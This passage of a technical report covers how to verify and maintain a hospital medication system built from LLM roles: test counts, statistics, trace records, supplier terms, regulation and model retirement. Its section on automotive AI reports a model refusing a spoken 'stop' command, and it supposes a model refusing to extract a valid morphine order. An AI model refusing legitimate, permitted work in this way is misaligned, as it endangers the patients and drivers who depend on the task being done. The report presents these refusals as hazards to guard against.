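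Containment works well here because breaking into a computer takes an action that software can block, whereas the model can give a patient dangerous advice just by writing a reply that the patient reads. The builder could restrict the answerer to choosing among replies that the hospital has approved in advance, but then it could answer far fewer questions. A nurse could instead read all 300 replies a day before they go out, which would take five hours at a minute each.

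## Verifying the model role by role and recording the trace

Engineers can test the software around the model with a stand-in that returns hostile replies, but they have to run the model itself to find out whether the extractor reads notes correctly. The bare model has no specification for that function, so the builder tests a role specification together with one fixed model version, and the results apply only to that combination.

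Even the layout of a prompt can affect a model's accuracy. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Results also transfer poorly between similar tasks. GPT-4o, for example, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another.

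A pass for the extractor is therefore weak evidence about the checker. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, analyse a similar case, in which an assessor uses a development method's past successes to predict whether its next project will succeed. If all *n* earlier projects succeeded and the assessor has no other information, the next one's chance of success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, if three of the ward's roles have met their limits, the fourth has an 80% chance of meeting its own. That figure is probably too high, because the formula treats the four roles as equally difficult.

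### Alone, with its neighbours, and in the whole system

The builder should test each role in three settings:

- **Alone.** Engineers give the role complete, correct inputs. The checker, for example, receives a full record and an order that they know to be right or wrong. If it fails, the fault is in the role itself.
- **With its neighbours.** The inputs come from the roles and software that supply them in service, mistakes included. The checker now receives the extractor's real errors and whatever parts of the record the software selects.
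- **In the whole system.** Doctors' notes go in, and engineers count the wrong orders that would reach a patient. Before launch, the hospital can run the system beside its existing process and discard the orders. Doctors may review those orders less carefully, since nothing depends on them.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how far tests of separate elements can support a claim about their combination. The system it tests finds the official hazard statements for a chemical. One agent locates the web page, another captures it as images, and a third reads the images. The researchers replaced the third agent with three models and kept each statement that a majority reported. From the models' separate results, they calculated that the combination would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of requests. The combined outputs gave a range of 1.2% to 5.0%.

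The ranges overlap, so the calculation was reasonable, if slightly pessimistic. But both ranges come from the same runs, and the researchers used saved pages as inputs. If the first agent had found the wrong page, all three readers would have received it and the vote could not have corrected the error. Only a test of the whole system would show how often that happens.

### How many tests a claim needs

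Suppose the extractor gets each note wrong with probability *p*. It will pass *n* tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the builder chooses *n* so that an extractor at its error limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a given limit requires a run of tests without a failure, and the number of tests is roughly 3 divided by the limit. A limit of 1 error in 1,000 requires 2,995 tests, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000.

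A role is likely to pass only if its error rate is well below the limit. An extractor that errs once in 2,000 notes, half the permitted rate, would pass all 2,995 tests only 22% of the time. One that errs once in 10,000 would pass 74% of the time. The builder can instead plan a test of about 4,740 notes that allows one failure, but must choose it before seeing any results.

Verifying several roles also increases the number of tests each one needs. If all four roles had a limit of 1 in 1,000, each role's verification could have a 5% chance of passing a bad role, and the chance of at least one wrong pass could reach 20%. For 95% confidence in all four claims together, the builder can split the 5% equally, so that each role gets 1.25% and needs about 4,380 tests.

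The checker is much harder to verify, because its limit applies only to orders that the extractor got wrong. It may miss at most 1 in 100 of those, so the builder needs to test it on 299 real extraction errors, and it must catch them all. If the extractor gets 1 in 1,000 orders wrong, finding 299 errors takes about 299,000 orders.

| Claim | Limit | Tests without a failure | Ward orders needed | Days of orders |
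|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor produces a wrong order | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 notes | 2,995 | 3 |
| Checker misses an extraction error | 1 in 100 | 299 errors | About 299,000 | 299 |
| Wrong order gets past both | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 orders | About 300,000 | 300 |

Dividing the hospital's target between two roles therefore saves almost no testing. Improving the extractor doesn't reduce the testing either. If it erred only once in 10,000 notes, the checker could miss 1 in 10 errors and testing it would take only 29 errors, but collecting them would take 290,000 orders. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that, in general, engineers have to measure directly how often two elements fail together unless they can assume that the elements fail independently.

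The ward produces 365,000 orders a year, so the hospital probably has enough past notes. At 60 calls a minute, the extractor could process 299,000 of them in three and a half days. Finding the errors would take longer. Software could compare each extracted order with what the pharmacy dispensed at the time. If 2% differed, pharmacists would need 150 hours to read about 6,000 orders at 90 seconds each. They would still miss any error that also appears in the pharmacy's records.

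A hospital that can't get this evidence before launch could start with a weaker claim and extra human review. Thirty days without a wrong order getting past both roles would support a limit of about 1 in 10,000.

### When the count misleads

The formula applies only if the tests are independent and representative of real use, the configuration stays fixed, and the people or software judging the outputs make no mistakes. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assumes independent trials only where each task starts in a fresh session. The extractor meets that condition because each call has a new context. An early mistake by the patient answerer can affect its later replies, so the builder should count a whole conversation as one test.

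Repeated runs of the same input are not independent tests of how a model handles new inputs. Tunctürk and colleagues submitted nine chemicals ten times each to three models. Treating every call as a separate test, they estimated that the best model's failure rate was between 0.05% and 3.6%. When they counted each chemical as one test instead, the upper end of that range rose to 33.5%. Another model failed seven times, all on the same chemical.

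*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each run as an independent trial and uses the results to predict failures over long use. This can show how often a model fails on the tested prompts. But if the ward's builder runs 300 notes ten times each, the test still covers only 300 notes.

Mistakes in judging the results also weaken the claim. If pharmacists overlook 1 wrong order in 10, the extractor needs 3,328 tests without a detected failure instead of 2,995.

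Unrepresentative tests can do far more damage. Suppose night staff write 20% of the ward's notes but only 2% of the test notes, and the extractor misreads 1 in 100 night notes and no others. Its true error rate is 2 in 1,000, twice the limit. It would pass a test on 2,995 representative notes about 0.25% of the time, but it would pass a test of the same size with this shortage of night notes 55% of the time. Adding notes in the same proportions would make the result look more certain without correcting the bias.

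According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), existing test cases often don't follow the pattern of real use. Engineers can compensate by weighting each result by how often that kind of input occurs in service. Zhao explains that this weighting also lets them test difficult notes more heavily, if they know the true frequencies.

Without such weighting, a collection of difficult notes is useful for finding faults but can't show how often the role fails. Zhao illustrates this with a study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A long list of corrected prompts is therefore weak evidence that the extractor has become reliable.

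### What testing cannot reach

Critical aircraft functions have much stricter limits than the ward. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, a single test system would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They identify one exception, a system that receives inputs slowly in service but that engineers can test quickly.

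The ward fits that description, though they also warn that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it. Testing could verify the ward's target of 1 wrong order in 100,000. But if the hospital also wanted to limit fatal errors to 1 in 10 million orders, it would need about 30 million tests without a fatal error, equivalent to 82 years of orders. The builder would have to rely on other evidence, such as an analysis of the dose-limit code for every possible input.

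Passing a test also promises less about the future than people may expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an assessor starts with no knowledge of a system and it runs without failure for a time t₀, the chance that it will run without failure for a further time *t* is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The extractor's 2,995 tests equal about three days of orders. By this formula, it has a 75% chance of getting through the next day without an error and a 50% chance of getting through the next three. An assessor with good reasons to trust the system could expect more, but those reasons need evidence too. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which 1,000 hours of testing supports a claim of a million hours only if the assessor essentially believed it beforehand.

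If the extractor fails and the builder corrects the prompt, the count has to start again with notes that nobody used to make the correction, because the correction may cause new errors. Repeated correction also brings diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

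### A proposal for statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems from test results. In the first stage, an authority publishes an acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations that the system must handle. In the second stage, a tool called RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records the model's confidence in its strongest wrong answer for each copy. It fits a normal distribution to those scores to estimate how often an alteration would cause an error. Another tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a safety margin.

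The first stage would work well on the ward. The hospital should set the limit before anyone sees the results, so that the builder can't adjust it to fit them. The second stage is much less suitable.

gRoMA's main weakness is that it starts only from inputs the model already gets right, so it measures how often small changes spoil a correct answer and leaves out any note that the extractor misreads from the start. The result therefore can't be an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, although Levy and Perl claim it is.

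The method's formal guarantee also often fails for text, because adding typing errors to a language model's input can produce scores that don't follow a normal distribution. Levy and Perl report that the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values. That is accurate for a model that is right 94% of the time, but 0.17 points is 1.7 errors in 1,000, which is more than the extractor's whole allowance.

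The safety margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can be from the true average. With this margin, supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million inputs, even if every score is perfect. Levy and Perl's example is a car's emergency braking system with a limit of one in a billion. Supporting that limit at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or more than 70,000 years of testing at a million images a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and present the example as a proof of concept, not a certification of a real system. The ward's builder could use altered notes to look for weaknesses, but should verify the error limit by direct counting.

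### From requirement to residual risk

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier aviation report that describes the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning as "statistical rather than deterministic". Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA partly compensates for this by asking developers to trace each model version to its data and training process. The ward's builder can't do that for a model someone else trained.

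It can trace each requirement to a role specification, a test set, a monitor and a record of the remaining risk. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) lists similar evidence for narrow models, including model configuration reports, verification results and monitoring logs. The entry for the extractor's error limit might read as follows (the values are invented):

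| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | At most 1 wrong order in 100,000 reaches a patient |
| Requirement | The order extractor shall produce at most 1 wrong order in 1,000 for notes in its domain |
| Role specification | Exact dated model version; prompt version 7; drug and abbreviation list version 31; temperature 0 |
| Test set | 4,380 notes drawn at random from the past year and not used to develop the prompt; two pharmacists judged every order and found no errors |
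| Monitor | Software counts the extraction errors that doctors correct and alerts the builder at 14 in a week |
| Residual risk | Only 9 test notes mentioned hospice care; a pharmacist reviews all such orders until the builder has tested more; the hospital's head of medication safety accepted this for three months |

The builder has to justify the monitor's threshold of 14 errors a week. The ward writes 7,000 orders a week, so an extractor at its maximum allowed error rate would make about seven errors. At that rate, chance alone would produce 14 or more about once in 18 months. If the error rate doubled, the monitor would raise an alert in slightly more than half of all weeks. A low count is harder to interpret, because doctors may have stopped noticing errors.

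The last entry records that the test included only nine orders from hospice notes. All nine were correct, but that is consistent with an error rate of up to 28% on those notes, even though the full test supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 across the ward.

When the monitor raises an alert, engineers can use the record to find the affected requirement, the exact configuration and the tests that failed to predict the problem. They can't trace the problem into the model itself, because nothing in the record links to the weights. For the same reason, they can't use the record to rule out other behaviour in the model or to tell which requirements a new set of weights might affect.

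### Whether interpretability supplies the missing link

*Interpretability* researchers try to explain a network's outputs from its internal activity. They can look for a pattern that becomes active when a particular idea appears in the text, then suppress it and see whether the output changes. Suppose the supplier found a pattern that was active whenever a note contained "qds", and the extractor stopped answering "four times a day" when engineers suppressed it. That would be good evidence that the pattern affects the extractor's answers for those notes.

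To justify a trace link, engineers would also need to know whether the pattern works for every note in the extractor's domain, whether another part of the network can override it, and what it does in the other three roles. They would have to repeat this work for each new model version, because its internal patterns may differ.

Aviation guidance does not depend on such links. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's approach may include more interpretable designs or techniques such as heatmaps that show which parts of an input influenced the output. When developers can't fully explain a model's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures.

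As of 2026, interpretability is therefore more useful to the ward for choosing tests than for completing the trace. If the supplier found that "qds" and "qd" produced almost the same internal activity, the builder could add several hundred test notes containing each. But the builder can't inspect the weights of a model that the supplier hosts, so it would depend on the supplier to look for and report such problems.

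## Setting terms with the model's supplier and controlling changes

The ward's test results apply to one version of the model. The supplier trained the model without knowing the hospital's requirements and decides how long that version stays available. The builder must keep meeting those requirements after the version is gone, so it needs terms with the supplier and a plan for replacing the model.

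### Precedents for parts designed before the system

Car makers often buy parts that a supplier designed before anyone ordered them. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The standard's guidance volume has a clause on these elements (ISO, 2012). The supplier develops the part to meet the requirements it assumes a future car will have. It also makes assumptions about the rest of the car, such as its timing, interfaces and safety mechanisms (Intertek, *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context*, 2026). The supplier passes these assumptions on in a safety manual. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, defines this manual as a description of the constraints and required activities for anyone who integrates the part.

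Suppose a chip's supplier assumes that the car will cut power to a motor within 10 milliseconds of an alarm. The car maker must confirm this. If its car takes 20 milliseconds, it has to change the car, ask for a different chip, or show that the delay is harmless. The supplier states what the chip guarantees and what it assumes about the car, and the car maker checks that the assumptions hold. A company that sold a model for reading medication notes could work this way. But the supplier of a general-purpose model has assumed no error limit for medication notes, so the builder of the ward's system has nothing to confirm.

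The medical software standard IEC 62304 has a category for software whose supplier may not have anticipated its use in a medical device. This *software of unknown provenance* either wasn't developed for the device in question or lacks adequate development records. According to the trade guide MedDeviceGuide, a manufacturer that uses such software must name each item and its version, write requirements for what the item has to do in the device, and review its known faults. This approach suits a general-purpose model because the builder writes its own requirements for each role. Reviewing the faults is harder. The maker of an operating system can publish a list of bugs, but no model supplier has a list of the abbreviations its model misreads on a particular ward, so the builder has to compile that list from its own tests.

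Aviation's guidance for shared computers, DO-297, allows acceptance in stages. FAA's *AC 20-170* distinguishes acceptance of the module, the application, the system and the installation. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) describes the European version, which depends on two ideas:

- A **usage domain** is an exhaustive list of the conditions under which a module keeps its documented characteristics. Each application's developer shows that the application stays within them.
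- A system is **composable** if adding an application doesn't invalidate anything that engineers have already verified about the others.

The ward is composable in this sense if separate contexts, accounts and call limits keep the roles apart, because the builder can then add a fifth role without retesting the other four. But nobody can write a usage domain for the model, because no list of conditions guarantees how it will interpret a prompt. The builder therefore can't accept the model once and rely on that acceptance for every role, as it can with the surrounding software, which it can specify and test.

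Even in aviation, EASA gives formal credit only for equipment that has its own authorisation, and the installer must still show that the equipment suits the system. EASA also expects engineers to assess how every open problem with a shared module affects each function that uses the module. The ward should adopt this rule. If a doctor reports that the extractor misread "qds", the builder should test the checker and the summariser on the same abbreviation.

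### What the automotive AI standard covers

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 to AI. It covers any AI method and any vehicle function. That range is too wide for detailed requirements, so it offers principles for building a safety argument instead. It has clauses on deriving safety requirements, managing datasets, and retraining and revalidating a model in service. Pretrained and general-purpose models do not appear in any of its headings. The closest topics in ISO's August 2024 draft are transfer learning (adapting a trained model to a new task) and distillation, which are in an annex of optional guidance.

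The standard's structure is still useful. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that the standard assigns AI-related safety requirements to an *AI system*, which contains one or more models and may also contain ordinary software that prepares inputs or processes outputs. The ward's requirements likewise apply to a role, which includes the software that checks replies.

Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, examine the gap for language models in cars. Car makers could once require good practice from data collection through to testing, but they have no control over the data or training of a model from a large AI company. The researchers gave 30 spoken commands to a voice-driven steering system with each of four models. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some models replied in under 0.1 seconds, but some of the more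 capable ones took many seconds. The experiment was too small to show how often such failures occur, but the refusal shows how a supplier's training can create a hazard in another company's product. On the ward, a model that became more cautious about opioids might refuse to extract an order for morphine.

### What to ask of a supplier

The builder needs information and commitments that a safety manual would normally provide. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) compares the retirement policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The first two rows of offers below come from those policies.

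| What to ask for | Why the ward needs it | What suppliers generally offer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version | Test results apply to one version only | Dated versions, which stop working when the supplier retires them |
| Notice of retirement | Retesting takes weeks | At least six months from OpenAI for generally available models and 60 days from Anthropic; an earliest shutdown date from Google; as little as two weeks for previews |
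| Known limitations | The builder can write tests for them | System cards and general documentation, with little about a particular customer's task |
| Evaluation results and their conditions | A score means little without the prompt, tools and safeguards used | Results on tests the supplier chose, which seldom resemble a ward |
| Incident reports | A fault that another customer finds may affect patients | Public accounts of some serious failures, such as xAI's explanation of Grok's |

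The builder should avoid preview models in any role that affects patients, since two weeks is too short to retest one. It should also ask the supplier to promise not to change a dated version, and check that the promise holds. One way is to send the same 200 notes every night and count how many replies differ from the saved ones. A few will differ anyway, because a model's replies can vary even at temperature 0, so the builder should look for a sudden increase.

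Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of retired models. That would help researchers who want to study an old model, but it doesn't guarantee customers continued access. A builder that needs to keep using one version indefinitely has to run an openly available model on its own computers, where no supplier can switch it off.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for *high-risk* systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its *intended purpose*, the use its provider specifies. The *provider* is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The provider of the ward's system is its builder, even though somebody else trained the model. Under Article 25, a hospital could also become a provider by giving a general chatbot a high-risk purpose, such as checking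 medication orders.

Article 53 requires the supplier of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that plan to build it into their systems. The documentation must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties. It must cover at least the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable uses, its input and output formats, and information about its training data. It need not include an error rate for a particular use or a notice period for retiring the model.

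Article 25 could fill some of these gaps. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. An exemption for free and open-source components excludes general-purpose models, which suggests that lawmakers meant the duty to cover model suppliers. The article doesn't specify how much help is enough, so the builder should still name each item it wants. Article 55 of the Act requires suppliers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but doesn't require them to tell their customers.

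These duties start at different times. Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, but for models released before that date, suppliers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. The later date would probably apply to the ward's checker if it counts as a medical device. Until then, the builder has to negotiate for the supplier's help.

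### An update can improve one role and damage another

The builder has to retest one role after editing a prompt, but all four roles may behave differently after it changes the model. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, gave an early demonstration with five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. They asked each model to identify abusive comments in two collections of text, using four prompts, and treated every pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of cases. One update lowered average accuracy by 16.8 percentage points on discussions between programmers and raised it by 11.8 points on general internet comments. The ward's roles differ from each other much more than these two versions of the same task do.

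Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones show the same mixture of gains and losses. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

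| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Specialist knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Advanced mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Advanced mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
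| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

When the researchers shuffled the version labels to simulate an update that changed nothing, their method detected almost no reliable changes, so chance doesn't explain these figures. However, they chose tests on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and results on an easier task, such as reading standard orders, would probably change less. But the ward can tolerate much less change, since its extractor is allowed to fail on only 1 note in 1,000.

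Nearly all of the drop in Sol's instruction-following score came from failures to match the exact format. With a more tolerant marking scheme, the score fell by only 0.04 points. If a new version added a stray sentence to 4% of its orders, the ward's software would discard those orders, and the extractor would miss its requirement to produce an order for 98% of notes, even if every dose was correct.

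An average can also improve while results for one group of inputs get worse. In the study by Ma and colleagues, abusive discussions made up 42.5% of the collection of programmers' discussions but accounted for 90% of the new mistakes. Suppose the ward's old model misread 10 of 10,000 notes, spread evenly, and the new one misreads 6, all among the 100 notes that mention hospice care. The overall error rate has fallen by 40%, but hospice patients now face an error in 6% of their orders. The builder should therefore set error limits for each important kind of note before it sees the new results.

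The comparison also depends on the prompt. One update that Ma and colleagues examined lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with a simple prompt and raised it by 5.1 points with a prompt that included examples. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes a company's method for replacing models, recommends against judging a new model with a prompt that doesn't suit it. The ward's builder should adapt each prompt before the comparison, on notes that it will not use for verification.

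### How other builders cope with retirement

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* reports that forced replacements have come roughly once a year. Kim used code changes on GitHub to study how open-source projects respond, and estimates that 82% of replacements came after the supplier had shut the old model down. Two coders judged that 40% of these late changes repaired a failure, while most of the others looked like planned work or tidying up. Many of the projects were small, so a hospital should do better. Experience didn't seem to help, though, since projects that had already been through one retirement were just as likely to be late for the next.

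People who had longer notice of a shutdown tended to switch to a replacement earlier. About 89% of replacements for Anthropic's models came after shutdown, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that had a year's notice. The OpenAI service also took more work to replace, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead.

In about 8% of genuine replacements, the failure was hard to notice because the program caught the error from the missing model and showed something else. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A similar mistake on the ward could be fatal. If the checker's software treated a failed call as "no warning", every order would pass once the model shut down. The software must instead hold the order and alert the pharmacist.

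### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices seek approval for some changes before making them. In a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided that it follows the plan. The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled software, from December 2024, asks for three parts. A plan for the ward might contain:

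| Part of the plan | Entry for the ward |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Replace the dated model version with a later one from the same supplier, and adapt the four prompts |
| Protocol for making them | The tests, error limits, approvals, installation steps and conditions for reversing the change |
| Assessment of their effects | Benefits and risks for each role, and for roles that depend on each other |

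The FDA expects the changes to be few and specific, and the device must keep its intended use. A manufacturer that will retrain its own model on more data can meet these conditions. The ward's builder can specify the tests precisely but can't describe a successor that its supplier hasn't trained yet, so it is unclear whether the FDA would accept "the next version" as a specific change. The FDA would be more likely to accept a plan that named a version already on sale.

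Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a *substantial modification*, which it defines to include only changes that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment. A builder that expects to replace its model every year therefore has good reason to include the replacement procedure in that first assessment.

### A forced retirement on the ward

Suppose the supplier announces that the ward's model will shut down in 60 days and recommends a successor. The builder first decides which evidence still applies:

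| Evidence | After the change |
|---|---|
| Function list, requirements and error limits | Reuse, because they come from the hospital's needs |
| Proof of the dose-limit software | Reuse |
| Tests of the surrounding software with hostile replies | Reuse, unless that software changes |
| Past notes and the pharmacists' correct orders | Reuse the notes and answers, but run the new extractor on them |
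| The extraction errors used to test the checker | Collect new ones, because the new extractor makes different mistakes |
| Grades for replies to patients | Grade again, because the new replies have different wording |
| Tests with hidden instructions, response times and the share of errors that doctors catch | Repeat |

The builder should also expect small incompatibilities. According to Xu and Wu, the three OpenAI models they tested don't accept a temperature setting. If the ward's next model doesn't accept one either, the builder must remove "temperature 0" from every role specification and measure how much the replies vary.

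**From day 1 to day 10**, engineers run the old prompts on the new model and correct the ones that fail. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a similar cycle at the software company Tursio, where engineers run tests, update the failing prompts, repeat until everything passes, and then test the current workload. Tursio's first model replacement took a couple of months, which would use up the ward's entire notice period. Later replacements took a couple of weeks with this procedure.

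During **days 11 to 25**, the new extractor processes the same 299,000 past notes as the old one. This again takes three and a half days if the supplier grants a separate allowance of calls for testing. The pharmacists' earlier answers are still valid, so they read only the new differences from the pharmacy's records. If there are 600, that takes 15 hours instead of 150.

The builder then gives the checker the new extractor's real errors. If the extractor makes half as many errors as before, the checker will have only about 150 to catch. Catching all of them would support a miss rate of about 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 100, but the extractor's error rate and the checker's miss rate together would still roughly meet the hospital's target. The builder saves no time on replies to patients. If the builder tests 4,380 conversations and a nurse needs a minute to grade each one, grading takes 73 hours.

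From day 26 to day 40, the new model runs beside the old one on 15,000 live orders, but doctors see only the old model's results. This can reveal problems that past notes cannot, such as slow replies on a busy morning.

If every role has passed, the builder switches on day 41, which leaves 20 days to switch back. It should write down the conditions for switching back before it makes the change. One could be five extraction errors in a day, which an extractor making errors at the highest permitted rate would reach by chance only about once in nine months. Others could be any dangerous order that gets past both roles, or a refusal to process a valid order.

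The extractor and the checker should go back to the old model together, because the builder tested the new checker on the new extractor's errors and has no results for a mixed pair. The summariser and the patient answerer can stay on the new model if they are working well. A builder with a longer notice period could likewise move the roles one group at a time.

If the new extractor fails its test on day 20, the builder must correct the prompt and start the count again on fresh notes. That could easily take the ward past day 60, when going back is no longer possible. Doctors would then have to enter orders on the structured form until the extractor passes. At a minute each, 1,000 orders a day would take almost 17 hours in total, or 40 minutes for each of the ward's 25 doctors.
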